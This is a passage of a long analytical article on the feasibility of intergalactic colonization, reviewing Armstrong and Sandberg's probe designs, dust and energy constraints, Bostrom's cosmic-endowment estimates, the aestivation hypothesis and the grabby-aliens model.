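Armstrong and Sandberg also considered a 35-ton fission rocket that stops from 0.5*c* and a 5 kg antimatter rocket that stops from 0.99*c*. Under the rocket equation, the mass required rises steeply with the speed from which a given engine must stop. A fission rocket would need 1.5 times the mass of Jupiter to stop from 0.99*c*. A probe sent to the most distant galaxies might hardly need a rocket, because the expansion of space would slow it relative to the galaxies around it. Their fourth design, a 1 kg probe launched at 0.99*c*, relies on this effect.

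Armstrong and Sandberg named rocket efficiency as one of the two weakest points of the design. The exhaust speed in step 2 is an upper limit that real engines would not reach. In the fusion reaction they chose, a neutron carries off about 80 per cent of the energy, and magnetic fields cannot steer neutrons into an exhaust jet. Halving the exhaust speed squares the mass ratio, so the probe would weigh about 6 million tons and the launch would take nearly 300 years instead of six hours. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that, for the 500-ton replicator, a fusion engine 45 per cent less efficient would extend the launch to a billion years.

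The engine also has to shrink along with the probe, so a fusion reactor that still works as the last of the fuel burns can weigh no more than a few grams. Sandberg later conceded, in the online discussion *Space colonization*, that he and Armstrong had "handwaved" the braking rockets, and that nuclear rockets are hard to scale down. If the smallest workable engine weighs a ton, the probe must set out with 450,000 tons of fuel, and collecting the energy for all the launches takes about 20 years. This is far longer than the six hours in the paper's title, but negligible on a cosmic timescale.

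There may be better ways to brake. A magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field pushes against the thin gas of the target galaxy, needs no fuel for thrust. Sandberg cited an estimate that it could slow a probe from 0.99*c* to ordinary planetary speeds in about two centuries. Armstrong credits Drexler with another option, in which the probe splits in two. The larger part flies on ahead and fires a laser back at a mirror on the replicator until the replicator stops.

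The laser saves fuel because the replicator no longer has to carry and slow down the fuel it would burn later in its braking. With a perfect laser and mirror, stopping 30 grams from 0.8*c* takes as much energy as 8 kg of fusion fuel can supply. Even if 99 per cent of the energy were wasted, the fuel would weigh less than a ton, compared with 13.6 tons without the laser. The remaining problem is keeping the beam on the mirror over enormous distances.

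### Dust between the galaxies

The other weak point is dust. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a probe can repair the damage from any impact of up to 800 kilojoules, roughly a grenade blast. At 0.99*c*, a grain of 1.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> kg carries that much energy. If it is made of rock, such a grain is about a hundredth of a millimetre across. They gave the probe no shield and proposed to send spares instead. The number of probes that must leave for one to arrive is

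*R* = exp(*dAρ*),

where *d* is the distance, *A* the area of the probe's front and *ρ* the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. They folded the probe up until it was only 1 square centimetre across the front. For the furthest galaxies *d* is 4.09 billion parsecs, or 1.26 × 10<sup>28</sup> cm, and they put *ρ* at 2.79 × 10<sup>−28</sup> per cubic centimetre. The exponent is therefore about 3.5. They calculated *R* as 30.7 and allowed 40 probes per galaxy. (The preprint gives the distance in this passage as 4.09 megaparsecs, a thousand times too small, but the value of *R* and the table of distances are based on the right one.)

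*R* is so sensitive to dust because each extra layer removes the same fraction of the surviving probes. Ten times as much dust raises 30.7 to the tenth power. The last column of the table gives the distance one probe in 40 is expected to cover.

| Dangerous dust, compared with the 2013 estimate | Probes needed for each of the furthest galaxies | Distance that 1 probe in 40 survives |
|---|---|---|
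| The same | 31 | 14 billion light years |
| 5 times | 27 million | 2.9 billion light years |
| 10 times | 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.4 billion light years |
| 100 times | 10<sup>149</sup> | 140 million light years |

With ten times the dust, sending 5 kg probes to all 4.13 billion galaxies, in the numbers needed to reach the furthest, would take more than two Earths' worth of material. Armstrong and Sandberg conceded that this much dust would make it "problematic" to travel outside the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. By their own formula, this overstates the difficulty. The Local Group is only about 10 million light years across, and 40 probes per target would still reach some five million galaxies directly. Settlers could then build new probes there and cover the full distance in about ten hops. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that a single probe could be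 expected to cross the local supercluster even if the dust were 36 times denser than they had assumed.

Armstrong and Sandberg took their assumed dust density from *A Direct Upper Limit on the Density of Cosmological Dust*, by Petric, Telis and colleagues, who pointed the Chandra X-ray telescope at a distant quasar for about 25 hours. Grains a thousandth of a millimetre in size would scatter some of the quasar's X-rays and surround it with a faint halo. The team saw no halo and concluded that such dust makes up less than two millionths of the critical density, the average density at which space is flat. Armstrong and Sandberg treated this upper limit as the true density and used a standard formula to estimate how many of the grains would be larger.

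Treating the upper limit on intergalactic dust as the actual amount is cautious only if the limit is correct. Corrales and Paerels (2012), in *Cosmological X-ray Scattering from Intergalactic Dust*, found that the original analysis had overestimated scattering at low energies. With those energies excluded, the same observation allowed five times as much dust. In the table, this increase raises the number of probes from 31 to 27 million.

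More recent work has found substantial dust outside galaxies. In *A Detection of Circumgalactic Dust at Megaparsec Scales with Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, McCleary, Huff and colleagues (2025) measured how this dust dims and reddens the light of galaxies behind it, and detected it more than three million light years from the nearest galaxy's disc. They describe the total amount as comparable to that inside galaxies. *A First Measurement of Circumgalactic Dust Reddening* (2026), which uses early data from the Rubin Observatory, cites earlier estimates that roughly half of a large galaxy's dust lies in its halo. *Exploring the Impact of Systematic Bias in Type Ia Supernova Cosmology* (2025), a study of supernova distances, adopts a dust density of five millionths of the critical density, two and a half times the figure Armstrong and Sandberg used.

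These results do not settle how many probes would survive, because reddening comes mostly from small grains. *Combined constraints on intergalactic dust* (2012) found that grains with radii between 0.05 and 0.25 micrometres could account for the observations. At 0.99*c*, even a grain with a radius of 0.25 micrometres would hit a probe with only about 100 joules of energy. The dangerous grains have a radius about 20 times larger, and nobody has measured how common they are between galaxies.

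Evidence about large dust grains in our own galaxy is mixed. *The optical constants and grain sizes of interstellar dust* (2025) used X-ray rings around a gamma-ray burst to show that ordinary grains become rare above about 0.25 micrometres, but the method provides little information about much larger ones. *Large Interstellar Polarisation Survey. III. Observational constraints on the structure of grains* (2026) notes that the Ulysses, Galileo and Stardust spacecraft have directly detected larger grains drifting in from interstellar space.

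Dust may be a few million times denser inside the Milky Way than outside it. Sandberg estimated that an unshielded probe could travel only about 3,000 light years through the galaxy, and less through its dustiest regions. Armstrong and Sandberg accepted that launching straight from the Sun might not work, and suggested staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy. Alternatively, probes could carry shields. For Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send one-gram craft to the nearest stars at a fifth of the speed of light, *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (2023) estimated that a shield would weigh 0.01 to 0.05 grams. Hoang (2016) calculated in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* that dust could wear half a millimetre off such a craft's surface. These results are only mildly encouraging, because a grain hits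 with about 300 times as much energy at 0.99*c* as at Starshot's speed.

Gas could also be a serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that drag on a coasting probe would be negligible, but they did not calculate radiation damage. At 0.99*c*, each hydrogen nucleus hits the probe with the energy of a cosmic ray. Over a billion light years, about 10<sup>20</sup> of them would strike every square centimetre of its front. A computer that stores its instructions atom by atom would need very good protection or constant repair.

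Constant repair is difficult for a craft meant to lie inert. In a 2014 review of interstellar travel, Nick Beckstead reported that the physicist Geoffrey Landis thought nobody had shown machines can last even tens of thousands of years, though Sandberg thought engineers could solve this. Beckstead found no book or scientific paper arguing that interstellar colonization is impossible in principle. He acknowledged that enthusiasts may be the only people who write about it at such length, but he did not think this fully explained the lack of good objections. His review covered interstellar flights, and intergalactic flights would last up to a million times longer.

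### Taking Mercury apart

To power the launches, Armstrong and Sandberg proposed a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate mirrors and generators orbiting the Sun. They suggested building it from Mercury, following an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, whose figure for computing power Bostrom had used in 2003. Half of Mercury's mass, made into mirrors, could surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

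The disassembly of Mercury begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. The panels turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, and a tenth of that power goes to lifting material into space, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Turning the material into working collectors takes five years. On these assumptions, the first square kilometre lifts about 34 kg a second, and in five years it supplies enough material for nearly 700 square kilometres of mirrors. Those mirrors send power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the planet would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

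Armstrong later called this feedback loop the main assumption. If the loop works even inefficiently, exponential growth makes up for most errors in the other figures.

Heat could limit how quickly machines could take Mercury apart. Lifting the material requires 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, and under the paper's assumptions nine times as much energy goes into processing and losses. If most of that energy turned into heat on the planet during the last four years of the work, each square metre of ground would have to radiate more than 20 times as much as a square metre of the Sun's surface. Keeping Mercury below about 700 °C would make the work take about 100,000 years, unless the machines did most of the processing in orbit.

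But the project does not need a whole swarm. At the same temperature, builders could make a ten-thousandth of one in about 20 years, leaving Mercury largely intact, and this partial swarm would collect enough energy for all the launches in another seven years. The estimate of a few decades can therefore still hold despite the objection.

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) instead proposes basing construction on Mars and estimates that it would take about fifty years. *Ground to Dust* (2025) considers orbiting swarms feasible and examines how collisions between their parts could eventually destroy them. This is a minor concern for launching probes, because the swarm is needed for only hours or years.

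### The six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how many galaxies a probe can reach at each speed by solving the equations of motion for coasting probes and multiplying the volume within reach by the average density of bright galaxies. The maximum comoving distance a probe can reach is 4 billion light years at 0.5*c*, 7.6 billion at 0.8*c* and 13.3 billion at 0.99*c*.

The energy behind the title is that of the fusion probes:

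1. At 0.8*c*, *γ* is 5/3, so a 15-ton probe has a kinetic energy of ⅔*mc*<sup>2</sup>, or 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules.
2. Two probes for each of 762 million galaxies make 1.52 billion probes, with a total energy of 1.37 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules.
3. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. The swarm turns a third of this into usable power and the launchers pass on half of that, which leaves 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> watts.
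4. Dividing the energy by the power gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

| Braking rocket | Speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies | Probes | Time to collect the energy | The same with a 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tons | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tons | 762 million | 1.52 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
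| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 0.99*c* | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Six hours is the longest of the four times for the small replicator. The preprint gives the kinetic energy of a probe without a rocket as 5.47 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules, which is ten times too high, but its total for that design is correct. Armstrong and Sandberg did not expect anyone to divert a whole star's power to the project. They argued that a civilization spread over a few stars could power the launches many times over with its spare energy.

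The six hours is the time needed to collect the energy, and the launches could take much longer. Launching 1.52 billion probes in six hours would mean firing about 70,000 a second. Armstrong and Sandberg suggested using lasers, particle beams or coilguns, which pull a projectile along a row of electromagnets without touching it, but they did not design any of these. A coilgun as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would have to accelerate a probe at about 40,000 times Earth's gravity to reach 0.8*c*. In *Space colonization*, Sandberg said that the launcher was the other part they had handwaved, and that he now preferred lasers.

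### High fan-out and the answer to Hanson

Earlier writers mostly imagined settlement as a series of short hops, stopping at each star to gather resources for the next. Armstrong and Sandberg pointed out that in empty space a longer flight needs hardly any more energy than a short one, so there is little reason to stop on the way. Their design has a very high fan-out, which means that one site launches directly to many destinations. The Solar System sends probes to every reachable galaxy. Each probe that arrives builds a swarm of its own and sends new probes to all the stars around it. Almost every star is then only two or three generations of copying from Earth.

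Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that an expansion with few generations of probes would have no tendency to waste resources and would be easier to control from the centre. This is their answer to Hanson, because selection at his frontier needs many generations to have much effect.

The answer addresses selection among the colonies, but not competition between the people who launch the probes. If many groups in the Solar System each send probes to the same galaxies, the fastest design arrives first everywhere, and one round of selection decides the result. Thick dust would weaken the answer slightly by forcing the probes to travel in ten hops instead of one, but ten generations are still very few.

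*Relativistic Colonization*, a blog post inspired by Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, argues that competition would return in another form. A probe that stays inert in flight lands at a single spot and needs tens of thousands of years to spread across its new galaxy. Suppose a rival launches 10,000 years later at almost the speed of light, and its probes gather material and multiply as they fly, so that they arrive all over the galaxy at once. By then the first probe's descendants have spread at most 10,000 light years from their landing site, covering no more than about 4 per cent of the area of a disc the size of the Milky Way's. If multiplying in flight is the better strategy, probes will compete to fly ever faster and will use most of the matter they pass as fuel.

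A commenter on the post objected that a probe can use material picked up on the way only after accelerating it to the probe's own speed, which takes a huge amount of energy. The first launcher could also cover each galaxy more easily by sending 100 groups of ordinary probes to different parts of it, which would raise the energy needed from six hours of the swarm's output to 25 days. The colonies would still be only two or three generations from home. The post is right that ten thousand years can matter to rivals, but it does not show that they would have to burn the resources along the way.

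### Why anyone would do it

A feasible project explains nothing about the empty sky unless somebody would want to carry it out. Armstrong and Sandberg offered five motives:

1. Some groups within a civilization will want to settle the universe. Their examples are utilitarians who want to fill it with value, space enthusiasts and certain religious groups.
2. Others, whether criminal or oppressed, will want to escape. A fast enough probe aimed at the edge of the reachable universe may be impossible to catch.
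3. The dominant group may want to stop both, and the surest way is to get everywhere first.
4. Spreading out protects against disasters. A nearby supernova threatens a civilization with only a few stars, and war threatens one with a single galaxy.
5. A civilization may take the universe to stop other civilizations from doing so.

The first two are stronger than they look, because sending probes to one galaxy takes so little energy. A group with a billionth of the swarm's power could launch a pair of fusion probes after storing energy for about eight hours. The authorities would have to watch every such group to prevent this permanently, and Tipler made the same argument about aliens.

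The third motive leads to the paper's idea of "police probes". A government with no use for other galaxies might still fill most of the universe with machines whose only job is to stop anyone else from settling there. These machines could wait unnoticed for as long as necessary. The fifth motive applies similar reasoning between civilizations. Each might be happy to leave the universe empty but cannot be sure the others will. Since a defensive launch looks just like an attack, each has a reason to launch first.

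Armstrong and Sandberg overstated their case when they wrote that grabbing the universe first always minimizes the risk. Police probes are also risky, since a fault in their instructions would reach every galaxy. Sagan and Newman thought wise civilizations would refuse to build replicating probes for this kind of reason. The plan also assumes that a probe already in place can defeat one that arrives later. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that someone still needed to find out whether an occupied galaxy can keep replicating probes out, and that much of long-term strategy may depend on the answer.

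### First movers and a single programmer

Near the end of the paper, Armstrong and Sandberg write that the scenario gives "a significant first mover advantage", which bears on whether the first launch decides everything. They were comparing older civilizations with younger ones. A species that starts a billion years earlier can reach far more galaxies before anyone else does, and before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. For two factions in the Solar System that launch ten years apart, the set of reachable galaxies is practically the same, so the earlier faction would gain mainly by arriving first.

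Armstrong and Sandberg's second remark concerns the idea that aliens are already here and keeping quiet. An early civilization might have filled our region with probes that stop anyone from building others. The silence would then not require many civilizations to agree, because a single decision-maker could have written the probes' instructions, and those instructions might never change. Armstrong and Sandberg said this would require the probes in place to have a large enough advantage over latecomers. They did not try to show that the probes would have this advantage, or that the instructions would last through billions of years of copying.

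### What the calculation implies about aliens

For their main conclusion, Armstrong and Sandberg reversed the calculation to find how many galaxies probes could have been launched from in the past and have reached us by now.

| Launched | At 0.5*c* | At 0.8*c* | At 0.99*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
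| 5 billion years ago | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

The possibility of intergalactic settlement weakens any explanation for the apparent absence of aliens that relies on luck within the Milky Way. Aliens could be fairly common and still be missing from one galaxy by chance, but they are very unlikely to be missing from millions. If self-destruction is the explanation, civilizations in all of those galaxies must have destroyed themselves before launching their first probes. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that the gap between acquiring dangerous technologies and launching probes could be as short as a few decades, so they considered self-destruction a less likely explanation and took that as good news for humanity.

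Because more galaxies are within range, the chance that a habitable planet produces an expanding civilization must be even smaller than Bostrom's argument about the Milky Way required. The calculation cannot show whether the unlikely step is behind us, which would be good news, or still ahead. Armstrong would bet on a very early step, at or before the origin of life, or else on a later biological one, such as the appearance of complex cells.

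Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that if we are alone, the part of the universe open to us is much larger than most people had supposed, and that humanity may be obliged to protect so large a future from risk far more carefully than people normally recognize. They cited Bostrom's 2003 paper only here, in the last sentence before the acknowledgements. They did not recommend launching early or estimate how much of the universe any one launcher would end up with.

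## How much one launcher could obtain: estimates from 2014 to 2026

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how many galaxies probes could reach, but not what those galaxies would be worth to whoever sent the probes. Bostrom estimated this in *Superintelligence* (2014). He measured the cosmic endowment by the number of stars that von Neumann probes could reach before the expansion of space puts the rest out of range. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> stars, and probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. He estimated that these stars could support at least 10<sup>58</sup> human lives, provided nobody else has claimed them. Later work on the size of the reachable region hardly changes this total, but alien neighbours could cut one launcher's share by a factor of hundreds or even hundreds of thousands.

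### From stars to lives

Bostrom probably started from Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, because his star counts match their galaxy counts multiplied by about 50 billion stars per galaxy. At that ratio, their 116 million galaxies reachable at half the speed of light would contain 5.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> stars, and their 4.13 billion reachable at 99 per cent would contain 2.1 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

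His lower estimate covers only biological humans living on planets. If one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or that settlers could make habitable, and a billion people live there at any time for a billion years, the larger star count gives about 10<sup>35</sup> lives of a century each. Artificial habitats in space could raise this to 10<sup>43</sup>. The figure of 10<sup>58</sup> is for people whose minds run on computers:

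1. Take 10<sup>20</sup> stars, roughly the number within reach at 99 per cent of the speed of light.
2. Surround each star with solar collectors that supply about 10<sup>26</sup> watts. Computers close to the physical limit of efficiency could then perform 10<sup>47</sup> operations per second around each star.
3. All the stars together support 10<sup>67</sup> operations per second.
4. A typical star shines for about 10<sup>18</sup> seconds, which makes 10<sup>85</sup> operations in total.
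5. Simulating a human brain in detail takes about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, so a life of 100 years takes about 10<sup>27</sup>.
6. Dividing 10<sup>85</sup> by 10<sup>27</sup> gives 10<sup>58</sup> lives.

Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, treats Bostrom's totals as perhaps the nearest precedent for such an estimate, and as an update of Bostrom's 2003 figures, which would give about 10<sup>45</sup> lives over a billion years. The updated totals are higher mostly because they include ten million times as many stars, with computers 100,000 times as powerful around each one.

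The Sun's lifetime output is about 10<sup>44</sup> joules, as the second and fourth steps imply, because their inaccuracies roughly cancel. The Sun gives off nearly four times the 10<sup>26</sup> watts in the second step, but a star like it lasts only about a third of the 10<sup>18</sup> seconds in the fourth. The assumption about computers is more demanding. A computer performing 10<sup>47</sup> operations per second on the Sun's whole output could use only about 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per operation, roughly the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at 120 °C. Bostrom had objected to a similar assumption in Ćirković's estimate. With the computers Bostrom assumed in 2003, the total would be 10<sup>53</sup> lives.

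### The wise-singleton threshold

In the book, Bostrom also considers how capable an agent must be to obtain all this. He defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", where a wise singleton is one that is patient and careful about existential risk. A set of capabilities is above the threshold if a wise singleton with them could settle and rebuild a large part of the accessible universe, as long as it faced no intelligent opposition.

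Bostrom thinks humanity is already above the threshold. A wise singleton with today's technology could go slowly, improving its education and decision-making before developing anything dangerous. Natural disasters are unlikely to destroy it in the meantime, and it would eventually acquire the missing technologies. He suggests that humans with stone axes may have been above the threshold 20,000 years ago, though he admits this is an odd claim about people who had no chance of forming a singleton. In *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion for an online reading group in 2014, one participant objected that the abilities of those early humans were closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours. Another replied that they had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

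If the threshold is this low, an agent without rivals gains little from being more capable, since it can acquire whatever it lacks later. But if an agent has rivals, a small advantage over them may decide who gets the resources. Bostrom's definition of the threshold excludes competition, and humanity is neither wise in his sense nor a singleton. The threshold therefore gives no reason to think that whoever launches first on a divided Earth would obtain the endowment.

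Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI without rivals could begin settling the universe by launching a single probe. Because this would take so few resources, even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to do it: the resources gained could go towards more computers and stronger defences there. He adds that this reasoning may fail if other powerful agents exist, and that nobody yet understands the strategic problems they would raise.

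### The cost of a year's delay

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls the region we could reach at the speed of light the "affectable universe". It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can currently observe. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year, which reduces the volume by about one part in five billion. About three galaxies therefore go out of reach every year.

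Three galaxies a year is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but losing 1 per cent of the total would take 50 million years. Ord concludes that there is no need to rush. He considers a year's delay worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or raises the chance of reaching the launch date by the same amount. Because the volume within reach grows with the cube of speed, a third of that improvement in speed would be enough. Raising the speed from 50 to 51 per cent of the speed of light would add 6 per cent to the volume, while a century's delay to achieve it would lose one part in 50 million.

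Ord also gives a reason to worry less about the wasted starlight in Bostrom's 2003 argument. Stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. A civilization that could get energy this way would lose little from the starlight radiated before it arrived, and the main physical loss from delay would be the galaxies passing out of reach.

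His distances assume that travellers keep up their speed, for example by stopping on the way and accelerating again. A craft that averages half the speed of light can then reach 8.25 billion light years, about twice as far as Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting probes, which gives it access to more than eight times the volume. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, stopping on the way nearly doubles the volume. The extra stops would also require more generations of copying, which Armstrong and Sandberg chose direct flights to avoid.

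Ord's range for the number of stars, 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup>, is much higher than Bostrom's. The top of the range is implausible, since 20 billion galaxies would have to average five trillion stars each, about 20 times as many as the Milky Way has. Mass provides a check. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that the stars within reach at 99 per cent of the speed of light have a total mass of 1.9 × 10<sup>50</sup> kg. At Ord's average of half the Sun's mass per star, that makes 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> stars, almost exactly Bostrom's figure. Extending the same density to the edge of the affectable universe gives about 3.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Cosmic endowment*, gives 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

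### Taking matter early and using it late

The main subject of Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković's paper is when a civilization should use what it has taken. They argue that it should expand early and then "aestivate", which is what animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. Their reason is that computing takes less energy in the cold, as in Ćirković's 2002 estimate. Erasing one bit uses at least

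*E* = *kT* ln 2

joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. As space expands, its background radiation will cool, until after about 1.4 trillion years it reaches a floor of 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees above absolute zero. A joule would then pay for 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures as it does today. At that rate, the energy in the Earth's mass would power more computing than the energy of the whole observable universe could power now.

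If they are right, a civilization has good reason to take matter early, because the expansion of space or a competitor may otherwise put it out of reach, but it can leave most of that matter unused for hundreds of billions of years. They expect it to leave machines on guard during the wait, much like the police probes of the 2013 paper. They proposed this as an explanation for why we see no sign of other civilizations, since a dormant one would give off hardly any energy.

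The multiplier of 10<sup>30</sup> is a theoretical limit. For a more realistic machine, Sandberg and colleagues expect cooling to stop helping at about a hundred-millionth of a degree, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. They calculate that one supercluster could then provide about 10<sup>93</sup> erasures. That is 100 million times the number of operations Bostrom estimated for everything within reach, partly because they assume the civilization can turn matter entirely into energy.

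Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a computer doesn't have to release its waste heat into the sky. A civilization with one hot body and one cold one can run an engine on the temperature difference, use the engine to erase bits, and put the disorder from the erased bits into the cold body. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the two bodies are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space. The universe today is full of matter that is far from equilibrium, so a civilization could start computing now and lose nothing by it.

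Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilization benefits from waiting only after it has taken control of all accessible matter and used up every temperature difference within it. Until then, even lukewarm, inert matter is useful, because a civilization can build containers from it, trap some of today's background radiation and use that radiation as another heat reservoir as the sky cools. They therefore reject the sleep but give a further reason for the expansion that comes before it. Their reply seems right for the universe as it is now, though they warn that their simple model may also fail in the very distant future.

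Launchers who want their galaxies to stay in contact can obtain far less. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, expansion will have cut off every cluster of galaxies from the others, leaving our Local Group with only its own 55 galaxies. Settlers could send matter home before then, but they would use most of it as fuel. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that even if settlers could travel out at the speed of light, only 7.7 per cent of the mass would be left after the trip back. That would still be about 2,700 times the mass of a supercluster. Launchers who care only that good lives exist somewhere do not need to bring matter home.

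### Neighbours

The estimates so far assume that only the expansion of space limits what the launcher can obtain. Ord points out that if dark energy, which causes the expansion to accelerate, turned out to behave very differently from what cosmologists expect, travellers might be able to reach an unlimited number of galaxies. Even then, a launcher's share would probably be finite, because it would eventually meet civilizations expanding from elsewhere. In the universe as cosmologists now understand it, such meetings could still happen long before the launcher had reached every galaxy within its range.

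From 2015 the physicist S. Jay Olson developed a cosmology of what he calls aggressively expanding civilizations, which spread in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. His method requires their speed, how common they are, and how the rate at which they appear changes over cosmic time. He estimated their speed from the fact that we don't see any, and how common they are by assuming that humanity arose at a typical time for such civilizations to begin. In his popular essay *Cosmic expansion is a given who inherits the cosmos is not*, Olson predicts that somebody will launch self-replicating probes late this century and that their descendants will eventually fill thousands of superclusters.

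Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, built a simpler version. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, keeps them until another grabby civilization displaces it, and prevents newcomers like us from arising there. Their model has three parameters:

1. **The number of hard steps.** Suppose life must pass through *n* steps, such as the origin of cells, each of which would usually take much longer than the time available. The chance of completing them all by time *t* then grows as *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. With six steps, twice as much time gives 64 times the chance. The authors estimate *n* from the history of the Earth. They use six as a middle value and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.
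2. **How common grabby civilizations are.** Like Olson, they treat today's date as a random draw from the dates on which such civilizations begin. Humanity does not have to become grabby for this to work. They compare it to estimating the gravity of a strange planet from how high you think you could jump, without jumping.
3. **How fast they expand.** We see none in the sky, which suggests a speed of more than half the speed of light.

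The inference to a high speed *v* depends on a selection effect. Suppose a civilization began at a particular time, close enough for us to have seen it by now. In a fraction (*v*/*c*)<sup>3</sup> of its possible locations, its settlers would already be here, and we would not have evolved to look for them. We could see the civilization before its settlers arrived from seven-eighths of the locations if they travelled at half the speed of light, but from only 3 per cent if they travelled at 99 per cent of it.

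In simulations where civilizations appear at random and expand until they meet, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

These galaxy counts include many dwarf galaxies, so the comparison with Bostrom's endowment has to be by volume. At the paper's galaxy density, one civilization's share would fill a sphere with a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. That volume is equivalent to between half a supercluster the size of our own and somewhat more than a hundred of them, far fewer than the thousands in Olson's estimate. It is also between one part in 200,000 and one part in 700 of the volume within reach at 99 per cent of the speed of light. If the number of lives is proportional to volume, Bostrom's 10<sup>58</sup>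 falls to between 5 × 10<sup>52</sup> and about 10<sup>55</sup>.

Neighbours also increase the fraction of our volume that we lose by delaying. Suppose they are equally far away on every side, expand as fast as we do, and would meet us after *t* years. If we launch *d* years late, the border is closer to home by half the distance a probe covers in *d* years, and we lose about 3*d*/(2*t*) of our volume. The table compares this loss with Ord's figures for a universe without neighbours.

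| Delay | Lost with no neighbours | Lost if we would meet them in 2 billion years | Lost if we would meet them in 200 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 1.3 billion | 1 part in 130 million |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.075% | 0.75% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.75% | 7% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 7% | 58% |

With neighbours, a year's delay therefore loses a share four to 40 times as large as it would without them. Even in the worst column, raising the chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent would justify a delay of up to about 1.3 million years. So rivals hundreds of millions of light years away are no reason for humanity to hurry its first launch by decades or centuries.

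Aliens may also make human extinction a smaller loss on a cosmic scale, because they would eventually use the galaxies that humans did not. Tarsney included this possibility among his nullifying events. How much it reduces the loss depends on how good the aliens' use of those galaxies is.

### The case against the grabby model

The strongest objection to the model is that it contains no direct evidence of any grabby civilization. Its estimate of how common they are is based on the date humans appeared and the assumption that this date is typical. Hanson and colleagues justify this approach by arguing that, without grabby civilizations, humans would have appeared suspiciously early. Most stars will live longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long, and if several hard steps are necessary for advanced life, most civilizations should arise late, around long-lived stars. They calculate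 that more than 99 per cent of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby aliens would explain our early date, because no new civilization could arise in an empty region once they had filled the universe.

The puzzle is much weaker if planets around small, long-lived stars are poor homes for life. They may be exposed to violent flares, or always keep the same side towards the star. If there are six hard steps but no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, humans could be in roughly the earliest tenth of civilizations, which hardly needs a special explanation. One reply is that life might take many routes to intelligence, and that ocean worlds would escape most of these problems. Nobody knows enough about such planets to settle the matter.

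An estimate should therefore give some weight to the possibility that we have no neighbours within reach. Someone who gives this a 10 per cent chance should expect humanity's potential share to be at least 10 per cent of Bostrom's endowment on average, because the case without neighbours alone contributes that much, far more than the crowded case. The model makes a small share more likely but has much less effect on the expected value.

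Another objection is that expansion may be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machines could spread while leaving only weak signs, so failing to see a frontier is poor evidence that none is coming. It recommends searching for alien artefacts nearby, for instance in images of the Moon. Ord describes how a patient civilization could hide. In each galaxy, it would delay visible activity until the light could no longer get out ahead of the civilization's final frontier, so others would discover it only when it reached them. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, they can no longer use their model to estimate how fast the aliens expand, but it predicts that astronomers could find long circular arcs in the sky where settled regions meet empty ones.

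If grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones, the model also implies that our galaxy has probably never had another civilization unless fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations ever becomes grabby. Humanity is still quiet, so finding the remains of even one other civilization nearby would suggest that our own chance of expanding is very small, as in the Great Filter argument.

### The figures in 2025 and 2026

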